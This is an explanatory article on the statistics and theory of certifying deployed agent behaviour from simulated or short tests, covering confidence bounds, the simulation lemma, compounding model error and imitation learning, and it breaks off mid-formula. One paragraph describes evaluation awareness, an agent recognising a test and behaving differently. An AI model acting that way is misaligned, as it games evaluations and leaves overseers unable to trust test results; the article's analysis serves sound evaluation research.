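# What evaluation in simulated or short episodes can certify about deployed agent behaviour

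## Tests, simulators and what a certificate says

In reinforcement learning and robotics, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Before deploying an agent, people usually test it in a simulator, for a short time, or both. They then use the result, such as a success rate or a count of collisions, to predict how the agent will behave in use. Statisticians, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have worked out when this inference is sound and how wrong it can be otherwise. The example of a delivery robot is enough to explain the few terms their results share.

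Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot to carry parcels along pavements. It tests the software in a simulated street for ten minutes at a time, and the robot makes one decision per second. At each second the street is in some *state*, which includes the robot's position and speed, its battery charge, where the pedestrians are and the colour of the traffic light. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. The robot takes an action, and the current state and that action determine the probability of each possible next state. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process.

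The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a probability for each action in each state. A real robot sees only part of the state through its cameras, so in practice its policy chooses actions based on what it has observed. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to a stopping point, such as a delivered parcel, a collision or the end of the ten minutes. The simulator then restores a starting state, with the battery full and the lens clean. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which behaviour counts, here 600.

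Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, say 1 for a second of safe progress and 0 for anything else. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward over the horizon, so it lies between 0 and 600 for the robot. We take the expectation because the street is partly random, so the same policy earns different totals on different runs.

For tasks with no natural end, researchers multiply a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1, and define the value as the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . With rewards of at most 1, this sum cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which Chi and colleagues call the effective horizon. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is under two minutes of the robot's time. A collision three hours into a shift would then carry a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁷, so a policy could have an excellent discounted value and still crash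 at that point in every shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that the choice of γ depends on the problem and that a value close to 1 is common. For an effective horizon as long as an eight-hour shift, γ would have to be about 0.99997.

The literature uses the word *simulator* for two different things. In the theory that Chi and colleagues survey, a simulator (or "generative model") accepts any state and action and returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities. An engineer's simulator is a stand-in for the real environment, such as a physics engine, a model learned from data, or a language model playing a customer. It draws from probabilities that somebody built or fitted. Theorems about the first kind assume that samples come from the true environment, so they don't address the engineer's concern that the stand-in may differ from it. The engineer's sense is the relevant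 one for testing.

### Four gaps between the test and the street

Say the robot completes 95% of its simulated deliveries without incident. The rate on real pavements could differ for four reasons.

The company may have run too few trials. With twenty runs, one lucky or unlucky pedestrian moves the measured rate by five percentage points.

The simulator may differ from reality. For example, wet paving may be slipperier than in the physics engine, or real pedestrians may step back onto the kerb when simulated ones never do. The same policy from the same starting point then leads to a different outcome in reality than in simulation.

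The test may be shorter than the deployment. An eight-hour shift is as long as 48 ten-minute test episodes with no reset between them. Over that time, mud builds up on the lens, the battery runs down, and small errors accumulate in the robot's map of the street. A fault that takes an hour to develop cannot appear in a ten-minute test, however often the company repeats the test.

The test situations may also differ from real use. The company tested on dry weekday mornings in a flat district, but customers also order in the snow and live on hills. An agent's *deployment distribution* is the set of situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. Even a flawless simulator run for the full eight hours gives the wrong rate if its mix of days doesn't match that distribution.

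Running more trials reduces only the sampling error. A million simulated deliveries would estimate the simulated success rate to within about 0.14 of a percentage point, but would not reduce the errors from the simulator, the length of the test or the mix of situations.

A street that is slightly too tidy probably changes the robot's driving only slightly. That assumption is unsafe for an agent that recognises when it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). Such an agent can base its behaviour on the detail that reveals the test, so a difference that looks trivial to the tester may lead to quite different behaviour. For these agents, the mismatch between test situations and real ones matters more than anything else on the list.

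### From a count to an interval

A *certificate* is a statement that some measure of real behaviour lies within given limits, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use the term for an interval that contains the true mean with a prescribed probability, typically 95%. The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated use. If many companies each ran new tests and computed their intervals this way, at most about one in twenty would get an interval that does not contain the true mean, and those companies could not tell this from their own data.

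*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) gets such an interval by treating a whole episode as one random draw and the simulator as "an elaborate random number generator". The resulting limits depend on the number of runs and the chosen error rate, not on the complexity of the robot, so a simulated hand with 20 degrees of freedom needs no more runs than a toy cart. The method assumes that the simulator exactly represents the dynamics and the uncertainty the robot will meet, and that the runs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Vincent and colleagues concede that these assumptions will never hold exactly in practice.

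The standard tool for an average is Hoeffding's inequality, which Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, states for sums of independent bounded variables. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the measured mean misses the true mean by g or more is at most 2·exp(−2ng²). Setting this equal to an error rate α and solving for g gives the half-width of the interval:

g = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

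If the robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs and α is 0.05, then g is about 0.043, and the true success rate lies between 90.7% and 99.3% with 95% confidence. Because g is proportional to 1/√n, halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. An interval of plus or minus one percentage point would take about 18,400 runs.

Real robots are slow and expensive to test, so real-world samples are often tiny. Chen and Weng give a toy case, meant to resemble a robot pushing a peg into a hole, in which the true success rate is 55% but eight trials happen to produce only one success. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.48 for eight trials, so the interval runs from 0 to about 60%, which is nearly useless but does contain the true rate. The t-test, which assumes normally distributed data, gives an upper limit of about 42% on the same results, which is below the true rate.

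Chen and Weng also warn about stopping rules. A limit computed for a fixed number of trials holds only if the tester chose that number beforehand. A company that checks a 95% interval every evening and stops at the first good one has less than 95% confidence in the result, because each check is another chance to get a good interval by luck.

A tighter bound is available when the measured failure rate is zero. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1−p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves (1−p)^n = 0.05, and for small p the solution is very nearly 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. A robot with no collisions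 in 1,000 runs therefore has a collision rate of at most about 0.3% per run, with 95% confidence. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the zero count, is about 4%.

### Average rates, any failure at all, and rankings

People read at least three different claims into a figure like "at most 0.3%", and evidence for one claim may not support another.

The figure means that, averaged over many deliveries of the tested kind, at most three in a thousand end in a collision. All of those collisions could happen at one badly designed crossing.

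It is much harder to bound the chance of at least one failure during a deployment. At a rate of 0.3% per run, the chance of at least one collision in the next 300 deliveries is 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%. For the next 1,000 it is 95%. This follows from the rule of three, which picks the failure rate at which n clean runs would have had a 5% chance, so at that rate another n runs have a 95% chance of containing a failure. A clean test, taken alone, therefore gives almost no guarantee that a deployment of equal size will be clean. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that.

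Upper limits on two agents' failure rates don't establish which agent is safer. Suppose robot A has 1,000 clean runs and robot B has 100. The rule of three gives limits of 0.3% and 3%, which differ only because A was tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare interventions may reach incoherent assessments, partly because its pessimistic bias compounds when they combine probabilities.

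Choosing the policy that tests best also weakens that policy's certificate. Vincent and colleagues give the example of 100 identical policies, each with its own batch of simulated runs and its own upper limit on cost. Because the policies are identical, the one with the lowest limit had the luckiest batch. If each limit holds with probability 1−δ, the guaranteed probability that the selected limit holds falls to (1−δ)^m for m candidates, or 0.6% for 100 candidates at 95% each.

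The correction is to hold every candidate to a stricter standard from the start by replacing δ with 1−(1−δ)^(1/m). For 100 candidates, the permitted error rate drops from 5% to about 0.05%, and the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of 7.6, so a thousand clean runs by the chosen policy would support a limit of 0.76% instead of 0.3%. Developers who try many versions of an agent and publish the best one's test result have the same selection problem, whether or not they correct for it.

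### The distance between two distributions

All of these limits apply to the distribution the tester drew the trials from. If the trials came from a simulator, 0.3% is a limit on the collision rate in the simulator. Applying it to the street requires some measure of how much the simulator and the street differ.

The usual measure is *total variation distance*. Levin (2010), in *Coupling*, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. With two outcomes it is simple subtraction. If a pedestrian at the kerb steps out within the next second with probability 2% in the simulator and 5% in reality, the distance is 0.03. One can also picture it as the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other: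 three points, from "stays" to "steps out". (Some papers add up the differences over all outcomes without halving the sum, which is the L1 distance and gives 0.06 here.)

Levin gives another reading of the total variation distance that is useful for thinking about simulators. It is the smallest possible chance that the simulator and reality disagree, across all ways of pairing their outcomes. If one random number between 0 and 1 decides both cases, the simulated pedestrian might step out when it falls below 0.02 and the real one when it falls below 0.05. The two then disagree 3% of the time, which is the minimum for any pairing. With two independent draws, they would disagree 6.8% of the time.

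The distance covers every event, including collisions, so if the distributions over whole episodes in the simulator and on the street are within a distance d of each other, the real collision rate is at most the simulated rate plus d. Vincent and colleagues add a similar allowance to their limits, using a related distance between the distributions of cost. With 3,000 collision-free simulated runs and an allowance of two percentage points, the limit on the real collision rate is 0.1% plus 2%, and a million collision-free runs would only lower it to just over 2%. The allowance has to come from outside the simulator, and Vincent and colleagues suggest using past experience or a comparison with real runs.

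They also checked what happens without an allowance, using Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For the "real" conditions, they used the same simulator and changed only how widely the runner's starting positions varied. The limits held less often than their stated confidence when the "real" spread was larger than the spread used in the tests, and more often when it was smaller. The policy and the physics stayed the same, so a wrong guess about starting positions was enough to make the stated confidence false.

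In practice nobody knows the distance between whole episodes, but an engineer may be able to estimate the *per-step model error*, written ε. This is the largest total variation distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one over all states and actions. For the pedestrian at the kerb, that distance was 0.03 over a one-second step. An episode has 600 such steps, and the simulation lemma, a basic theorem of reinforcement learning, bounds how much the error can build up over them.

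## A simulator that is slightly wrong at every step

A machine with two states, working and broken, is the smallest system in which such errors build up. Lobel and Parr (2024) use it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to show how large the accumulated error can get. The machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 once it is broken. The real machine never changes state, so if it starts out working it works forever. The simulated machine breaks with probability ε at each step and then stays broken. There are no actions to choose between, so the two versions differ only because of the simulator's error.

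The per-step model error is exactly ε. In the working state, the simulator moves a share ε of the probability from "working" to "broken", and in the broken state it makes no error. With γ = 0.99, the real machine has a value of 1/(1−γ) = 100. The simulated machine is still working after t steps with probability (1−ε)^t, so its value is the sum of γ^t(1−ε)^t over all t, which is 1/(1−γ(1−ε)). For ε = 0.01, this is 50.3, about half the true value, even though the simulator's error at each step is never more than 1%.

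The simulator in this version is too pessimistic, but swapping the two machines makes it too optimistic. A simulator that lacks a fault that occurs in 1% of real steps predicts a value of 100 for a machine whose true value is 50.3. The bounds below hold for errors in both directions.

### The classic bound

The simulation lemma, which limits this gap for any policy, comes from work on learning rather than testing. Kearns and Singh (1998) wanted an algorithm that could start in an unknown environment and reach near-optimal reward within a number of actions they could bound in advance. Such an algorithm builds a model from the transitions it has counted so far, so they had to show that a policy's value in a nearly correct model is close to its real value. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) is the full version of their 1998 conference paper.

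The usual proof rests on a recursion: the value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the average value of the next state. Fix a policy. Let V(s) be its real value from state s and V̂(s) its simulated value, and let P and P̂ be the real and simulated probabilities of the next state s′. If the simulator has the rewards right, then

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

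Subtracting one line from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum containing P − P̂ is the cost of landing in the wrong state now. At most a share ε of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it from the best possible state to the worst changes the average value by at most ε/(1−γ). The sum containing V − V̂ is the error carried back from later steps. It is an average of gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest gap over all states, D. Therefore

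D ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the classic bound:

D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

Lobel and Parr write it as γε_T/(2(1−γ)²), where ε_T is the L1 distance, or 2ε.

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is squared in the classic bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with errors in rewards, which do much less harm. If each simulated reward is off by up to ε_R, the bound grows by only ε_R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a 1% error in rewards adds at most 1 to the gap, while a 1% error in transitions gives a classic bound of 99. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly divides the error at each step into *response error* (the wrong reward in a given state) and *state-displacement error* (the right reward for a state the real system would not be in). The whole gap in the two-state machine is state-displacement error.

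Versions of the lemma measure the simulator's error differently, so anyone applying one should check which measure it uses. Lobel and Parr note that Kearns and Singh's original condition applied to each transition probability separately, and that later authors replaced it with a condition on the distance between whole distributions. The difference matters when a state has many possible successors. If there are 1,000 and the simulator misjudges each probability by at most 0.001, the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions can be as large as 0.5.

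### Counting misplaced probability only once

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the classic bound is 990, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the recursion, which allows a fresh share ε of *all* the probability to go astray at every step, including probability that went astray earlier. One can see this by writing the classic bound as a sum over time:

γε/(1−γ)² = Σ γ^t · tε

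So the classic proof in effect takes the misplaced share after t steps to be tε, which is 200% after 200 steps if ε = 0.01. If each working machine in a simulated group of 1,000 has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, about ten break at the first step, but only the 990 survivors can break at the second. After 200 steps, about 866 have broken. The proof counts ten at every step, which gives 2,000.

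Lobel and Parr avoid the double counting by tracking the *overlap* between the real and simulated state distributions. The overlap is the smaller of each state's real and simulated probabilities, summed over all states. This sum equals 1 minus the total variation distance.

Both runs start in the same state, so their state distributions initially overlap completely, with a shared probability of 1. From any one state, the real and simulated next-state distributions overlap by at least 1−ε, so each step preserves at least that fraction of the existing overlap. Some of the probability outside the overlap may also become shared again, which would only increase the overlap. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1−ε)^t, and the misplaced share is at most 1−(1−ε)^t, which never exceeds 100%.

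Only the misplaced share can earn different rewards in reality and in the simulator, and the most it can lose is 1 per unit of probability, when one side earns 1 and the other 0. Summing over time gives

D ≤ Σ γ^t [1 − (1−ε)^t] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

The two machines differ by exactly this amount, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. The example attains the bound because every step of the argument holds with equality. The overlap shrinks by exactly the factor 1−ε at each time step, since a broken machine never rejoins the working ones, and each broken machine earns the worst reward instead of the best. For γ = 0.99, the two bounds compare as follows.

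| Per-step error ε | Classic bound | Tight bound | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |

The classic bound nearly agrees with Lobel and Parr's tight bound for small errors, and they show that it is the best linear approximation to theirs as the error goes to zero. The classic bound becomes useless once ε reaches about 1−γ, or about one error per effective horizon, where the tight bound is half the maximum value.

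Lobel and Parr also explain the result by treating discounting by γ as a 1−γ chance that the process stops at each step. The simulator's error adds another way to stop, so the simulated machine behaves like a correct one with discount factor γ(1−ε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 0.9801, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

Without discounting, the same argument over H steps gives a gap of at most H − (1−(1−ε)^H)/ε. With ε = 0.01, the simulated machine loses 0.44 steps' worth of reward out of 10, 36.6 out of 100 and 500 out of 600. In a ten-step test, simulator and reality would therefore differ by less than 5%, but over the 600 steps of the delivery robot's ten-minute episode they differ by more than 80%.

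Few systems are like this one, where a broken machine stays broken. Suppose instead that a broken machine has a 10% chance of repair at each step, both in reality and in the simulator. The simulator's per-step error is still 0.01, because it is wrong only about how often a working machine breaks. But the simulated machine now spends at most about 9% of its time broken, and for γ = 0.99 the gap drops from 49.7 to 8.3. The lemma gives the same limit on the gap in both cases, because ε does not measure whether a mistake can be reversed.

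### When the policy was optimised in the simulator

So far we have bounded how far a fixed policy's simulated value can be from its real one. Developers often also use the simulator to find the policy, and the policy they find is worse than the best policy for the real world by at most twice that bound.

Suppose a simulator's estimate of any policy's value can be off by up to 9. Policy A has a real value of 60 but scores 51 in the simulator, while policy B has a real value of 42.1 but scores 51.1. An optimiser picks B, and the developer loses 17.9 in real value. The loss can't exceed 18, because the optimiser picks B only if it scores at least as high as A, and each score can be off by at most 9.

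*Model approximation* (2024), lecture notes on moving policies from simulation to reality, derives the same factor of two. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies it to agents choosing among candidate actions in machine-learning work. The paper bounds the error of an H-step simulation by min{1, Hε}, the classic count capped at 100%, and adds the error of whatever evaluates the final state. If the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than twice the total error, the simulator is guaranteed to select it. The paper's alternative, predicting the reward directly, removes the factor H but keeps the factor of two, and the predictor has to be accurate for every candidate.

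The factor of two applies when comparing B with the best possible policy. The ordinary bound still holds for a prediction of B's own real value, because the lemma covers every policy at once. More runs would not shrink the simulator's error the way they shrink sampling luck among identical policies. They would only make the developer more certain of choosing B. An optimiser tends to find the policies that the simulator overvalues, so the actual error for the chosen policy is likely to be nearer the limit than for a policy picked for other reasons.

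### Averaging the error over the states that matter

The lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, even ones the agent never encounters. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson avoids this strictness by writing the lemma as an exact equation, which can be checked by hand for the two-state machine. With ε = 0.01, the simulated machine makes a discounted total of 50.25 visits to the working state. At each visit, the simulator's error is 1% of the real value of 100, or 1. Multiplying the visits by this error and by γ gives 0.99 × 50.25 × 1, or 49.7.

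The calculation also works the other way round. The real machine makes 100 discounted visits to the working state, and the simulator loses 1% of a *simulated* value of 50.25 at each visit, which again gives 49.7. Course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI, 2025) state both versions for a finite number of steps. The classic bound of 99 combines the larger number of visits with the larger value.

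Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the version with real visits:

gap ≤ V_max/(1−γ) × (average L1 error over the states and actions that the policy meets in reality)

Here V_max is the largest possible total reward. Replacing the L1 error with the average total variation distance, written ε̄, tightens this to γ·V_max·ε̄/(1−γ).

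A simulator's average error per step can be far smaller than its worst error. The delivery robot's simulator had an error of 0.03 for the pedestrian at the kerb. If it were that wrong at every second of a 600-second episode, the bound would allow a gap of 567 out of 600, which is too large for the simulation to guarantee anything useful. If instead a pedestrian stands at the kerb in only 2% of seconds, spread evenly over the episode, and the simulator is exact otherwise, then the average error ε̄ is 0.0006 and the gap is at most 108. The chance that the simulated and real episodes differ at all is at most 600 × 0.0006, or 36%.

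An average of this kind applies to only one policy. If a new version of the robot drove closer to the kerb, it would meet the error more often, and the old average would no longer hold. Luo and colleagues give a form of the lemma for data from one policy and predictions about another. One term covers the model's average error, and the other covers how much the two policies differ, because differences in policy compound just as model errors do. Both terms contain (1−γ)² in the denominator and the square root of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts draws from another. Because of the square root, the policies must be very close for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and a perfect model, the bound allows a gap of 89 out of 100 when the divergence between the policies is only 0.00001.

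### Linear or quadratic growth

Jiang says the error grows linearly with the horizon and Luo and colleagues say it grows quadratically, but they are describing the same inequality. Jiang counts only the factor 1/(1−γ) and treats V_max as a constant. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, V_max is itself 1/(1−γ), so the product is quadratic in the horizon.

The reward determines which description fits. If an episode gives a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel and no other reward, the total cannot exceed 1 however long the episode lasts, and the error grows at most linearly with the number of steps. The same is true of the probability of any single event, such as a collision. If rewards accumulate at every step, an early mistake can affect all the later ones, so doubling the number of steps doubles both the chances of a mistake and the reward that each mistake can affect. The error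 can then grow quadratically, but only for a while, because it can't exceed the total reward. In the undiscounted two-state machine with ε = 0.01, going from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the loss by 83, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 25. Once nearly all the simulated machines have broken, the loss grows by one per step.

In the linear case, the delivery robot's simulator would need a worst-case ε of about 1 in 30,000 to justify the certificate's allowance of two percentage points over 600 steps.

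### Why a well-trained model can still have a large ε

Many simulators are models learned from data, and their developers report how well the models predict. Jiang argues that, with the usual training methods, a low prediction error does not imply a low ε. He uses this to explain why practitioners regard learned models as especially prone to compounding error, even though in theory errors compound no faster in model-based learning than in model-free learning. In his account, the error at each step was never small in the sense the theorem requires.

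In the theoretical account, the model outputs a probability for every possible next state, and training maximises the probability of the transitions in the data (*maximum likelihood*). With enough data and a rich enough model class, this makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence small, and so, by a standard inequality, the total variation distance is small too. The lemma then applies if the data cover the states that the policy visits.

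Much practical work instead uses a model that outputs one predicted next state and is trained to minimise the squared distance between that prediction and what happened. Squared distance can be a sensible measure, but a small squared distance doesn't guarantee a small total variation distance. If the robot ends up 1.000 metres from the kerb and the model predicts 1.001 metres, the squared error is tiny, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two outcomes are different states.

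Jiang cites experiments in Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) as evidence that such small discrepancies can be serious. Talvitie used a simple video game, Shooter, in which the player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired, gains 10 for hitting a target, and gains another 10 for hitting the column that contains the target's bullseye. The bullseyes move from side to side. The learned model predicts each pixel from the previous image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model mispredicts some bullseyes, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

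A misplaced bullseye matters, even though a player can score without hitting bullseyes, because it produces an image that the real game would never show. The model was not trained on such images, so it makes more mistakes on the next one, and after a few steps the targets themselves disappear. This happened with the model that had the lowest possible one-step error. Talvitie describes another model that makes the same errors on real images but gives reasonable predictions when its input is garbled, and is useful for planning. Measuring one-step error on real images could not distinguish the two models.

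Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and to train the model to predict the game's next image from the model's own current image, errors included. The model learns to recover from its mistakes. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, this training produced a good policy where standard training failed. With stationary bullseyes, which the model could represent perfectly, standard training did better. When Talvitie used one model for all time steps, training was unstable, and performance fell as the training runs grew longer, because each attempt to correct a badly garbled image changed the images the model would produce next. Using a separate model for each step avoided the problem.

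Talvitie proved that error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the value gap than ordinary one-step error, but only for deterministic environments and for policies that choose actions without looking at the state. In a random environment, the method can penalise a perfect model. If a fair coin lands heads in the game and tails in the model, the model's next prediction is "tails", which counts as an error even though the model has the coin's probabilities exactly right.

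Jiang finds a related flaw in a popular loss associated with MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning in a learned model. This loss replays a recorded sequence of actions in the model and compares only the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. In Jiang's example, the first step leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left earns a reward of 1 in A, going right earns 1 in C, and the other action in each state earns 0. A wrong model always leads to a state B, where both actions earn ½. The true model has an expected squared error of ½, because the state it draws differs from the recorded one half the time, while the wrong model has an error of only ¼. Training with unlimited data would therefore favour the wrong model. A policy that looks at the state and picks the rewarded action has a value of ½ in the wrong model, but its real value is 1.

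The loss can still fail in a deterministic environment. Jiang constructs a model that is right about every action sequence except one: it predicts a reward of 100 for going right at every step, when the real reward is 0. An episode of H random actions follows that sequence with probability (½)^H, or about one in a billion for 30 steps. A realistic amount of data will therefore almost never reveal the error, even though the data cover every real state and action well. A policy optimised in this model would go right at every step.

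### Continuous systems

Total variation is often too strict a measure for quantities that vary continuously, such as position, speed and temperature, as the robot one millimetre from its predicted position shows. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the *Wasserstein distance* instead. To calculate it, one moves probability until one distribution matches the other, multiplies each amount moved by the distance it travels, and adds the results, choosing the moves that make the total smallest. If a shop's simulator assumes that daily demand is 10 or 12 units with equal probability, and it is really 11 or 13, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1 unit of demand.

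How such errors grow depends on whether the system pulls nearby states together or pushes them apart. Asadi and colleagues measure this with the *Lipschitz constant* K, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If the model's one-step Wasserstein error is at most Δ everywhere, then after n steps with a fixed sequence of actions the error is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

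Here K is the smaller of the constants for the real system and the model. The reasoning resembles the classic recursion, in which at each step the existing error grows by a factor of at most K and the model adds a new error of at most Δ.

If the one-step error is one millimetre and K = 0.9, the total error over a run of 100 steps never exceeds 10 millimetres, because old errors fade. The bound rises to 100 millimetres with K = 1 and to about 138 metres with K = 1.1. Asadi and colleagues give a system that reaches the bound, in which the real state is multiplied by K at every step and the model does the same but adds Δ.

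The theorem assumes that the actions don't respond to the state. A controller that does respond can change the constant. For example, a pole standing on a cart falls over if left alone, so small differences grow, but a good controller brings it back upright and makes them shrink. The same simulator may therefore predict a stabilising policy well and an unstable one badly.

Asadi and colleagues bound the gap in value at γK_RΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK)) for a process whose reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance. The formula requires γK to be below 1, so that discounting outpaces the growth of the error. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900·K_RΔ for K = 1, which has the same form as the classic bound, and 908·K_RΔ for K = 0.9. For K = 1.1 the formula gives no bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap still can't exceed 100, but a prediction that far off contains no information. *Model approximation*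 applies this type of bound to the shop, where K = 1 because an error in stock carries over unchanged to the next day. The loss from ordering stock according to the wrong demand distribution is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times a cost per unit times the Wasserstein distance.

Asadi and colleagues also tested whether restricting K in a learned model helps. They trained models of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, with different caps on the size of the network's weights. They then trained policies inside the models and ran them in the actual tasks. An intermediate cap gave the best policies in both tasks. A very low cap prevents the model from representing the real motion, and a high one lets its errors grow. In a separate test with 100,000 small random processes, Wasserstein error tracked the error in value better than total variation did when neighbouring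 states had similar rewards, but not when rewards were random.

### Measuring the per-step error

All of these results depend on ε, the simulator's worst-case error over all states and actions, which testers seldom know. Luo and colleagues remark that it is "not easily achieved or assessed" in practice. To keep the gap within 5% of the maximum value at an effective horizon of 100 steps, ε must be at most about 0.0005. Suppose the simulator leaves out some event. By the rule of three, showing that the event is at least that rare in reality takes about 5,700 real observations without it, all of the same action in the same state. For an effective horizon as long as the robot's eight-hour shift, it takes about 1.6 million. The tester would have to repeat this for every other combination of state and action, including the dangerous ones.

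There may be no well-defined state to return to. Kearns and Singh warn that their results assume the agent can observe the state, which may be impractical for some problems. Two street scenes that look identical to the robot's cameras can differ in what the pedestrian is about to do, just as two identical images in Shooter can differ in which way the bullseye is moving. If a physics engine always returns the same outcome while reality varies continuously, the total variation distance is 1 and the lemma provides no guarantee, however accurate the engine is.

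Jiang's average is less demanding, but it is taken over the states that the policy visits in reality. To estimate it directly, the tester has to run the policy in the real world for the full horizon, and could then just add up the real rewards. Records from an earlier policy can replace those runs if they cover the same states. If the new policy visits no state-action pair more than five times as often as the old one did, its average error is at most five times the recorded average. But nobody knows that ratio of visits for a policy that has run only in the simulator.

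## Controllers trained to copy an expert

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two worlds, but errors can build up in the same way when an expert's policy and an imperfect copy of it run in the same world. Suppose a team records a skilled driver and trains a controller to choose the driver's action in each recorded situation. On recordings held back from training, the controller and driver agree 99.9% of the time. The controller then drives alone on a real road in real traffic, so the only error is in its policy.

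Researchers call this *imitation learning*. Its simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, treats the recordings as ordinary labelled examples. A copy's error rate is much easier to measure than a simulator's ε, because every recorded situation comes with the expert's action. But the recordings contain only situations the expert got into, and the controller may get into others when it acts on its own.

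### One mistake in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Let ε be the controller's error rate on the expert's situations, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

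J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost. Until its first mistake, the controller is in the same situations the expert would be in, so the chance that it makes any mistake within T steps is at most εT. After a mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went. The recordings give no information about its behaviour there, so the bound has to allow the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives εT².

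In the worst case, one wrong turn takes the controller off the road and it fails at every later step, just as the two-state machine stays broken. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the same arithmetic gives 368 expected failed steps out of 1,000, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would give 1.

| Steps T | Error rate × steps | Expected failed steps | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
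| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Ross and Bagnell gave a problem in which the extra cost does grow quadratically, so the growth is not an artefact of the proof. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has only its own previous output. The expected number of wrong items is T/2 − (1−(1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, or about 284 when T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. The same formula holds for a sequence of two symbols in which a wrong output stays wrong until another mistake flips it back. So a system that recovers only by accident can still get more than a quarter of its steps wrong.

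### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing examples:

1. Record the expert driving and train a controller on the recordings.
2. Let the current controller drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new controller on the whole collection.
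5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the controller that performs best in validation.

If the controller tends to drift towards the left kerb, the next round of data will include situations near that kerb and the expert's corrections for them.

The guarantee for DAgger measures the error rate on the controller's *own* situations. It also uses a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound is then

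J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

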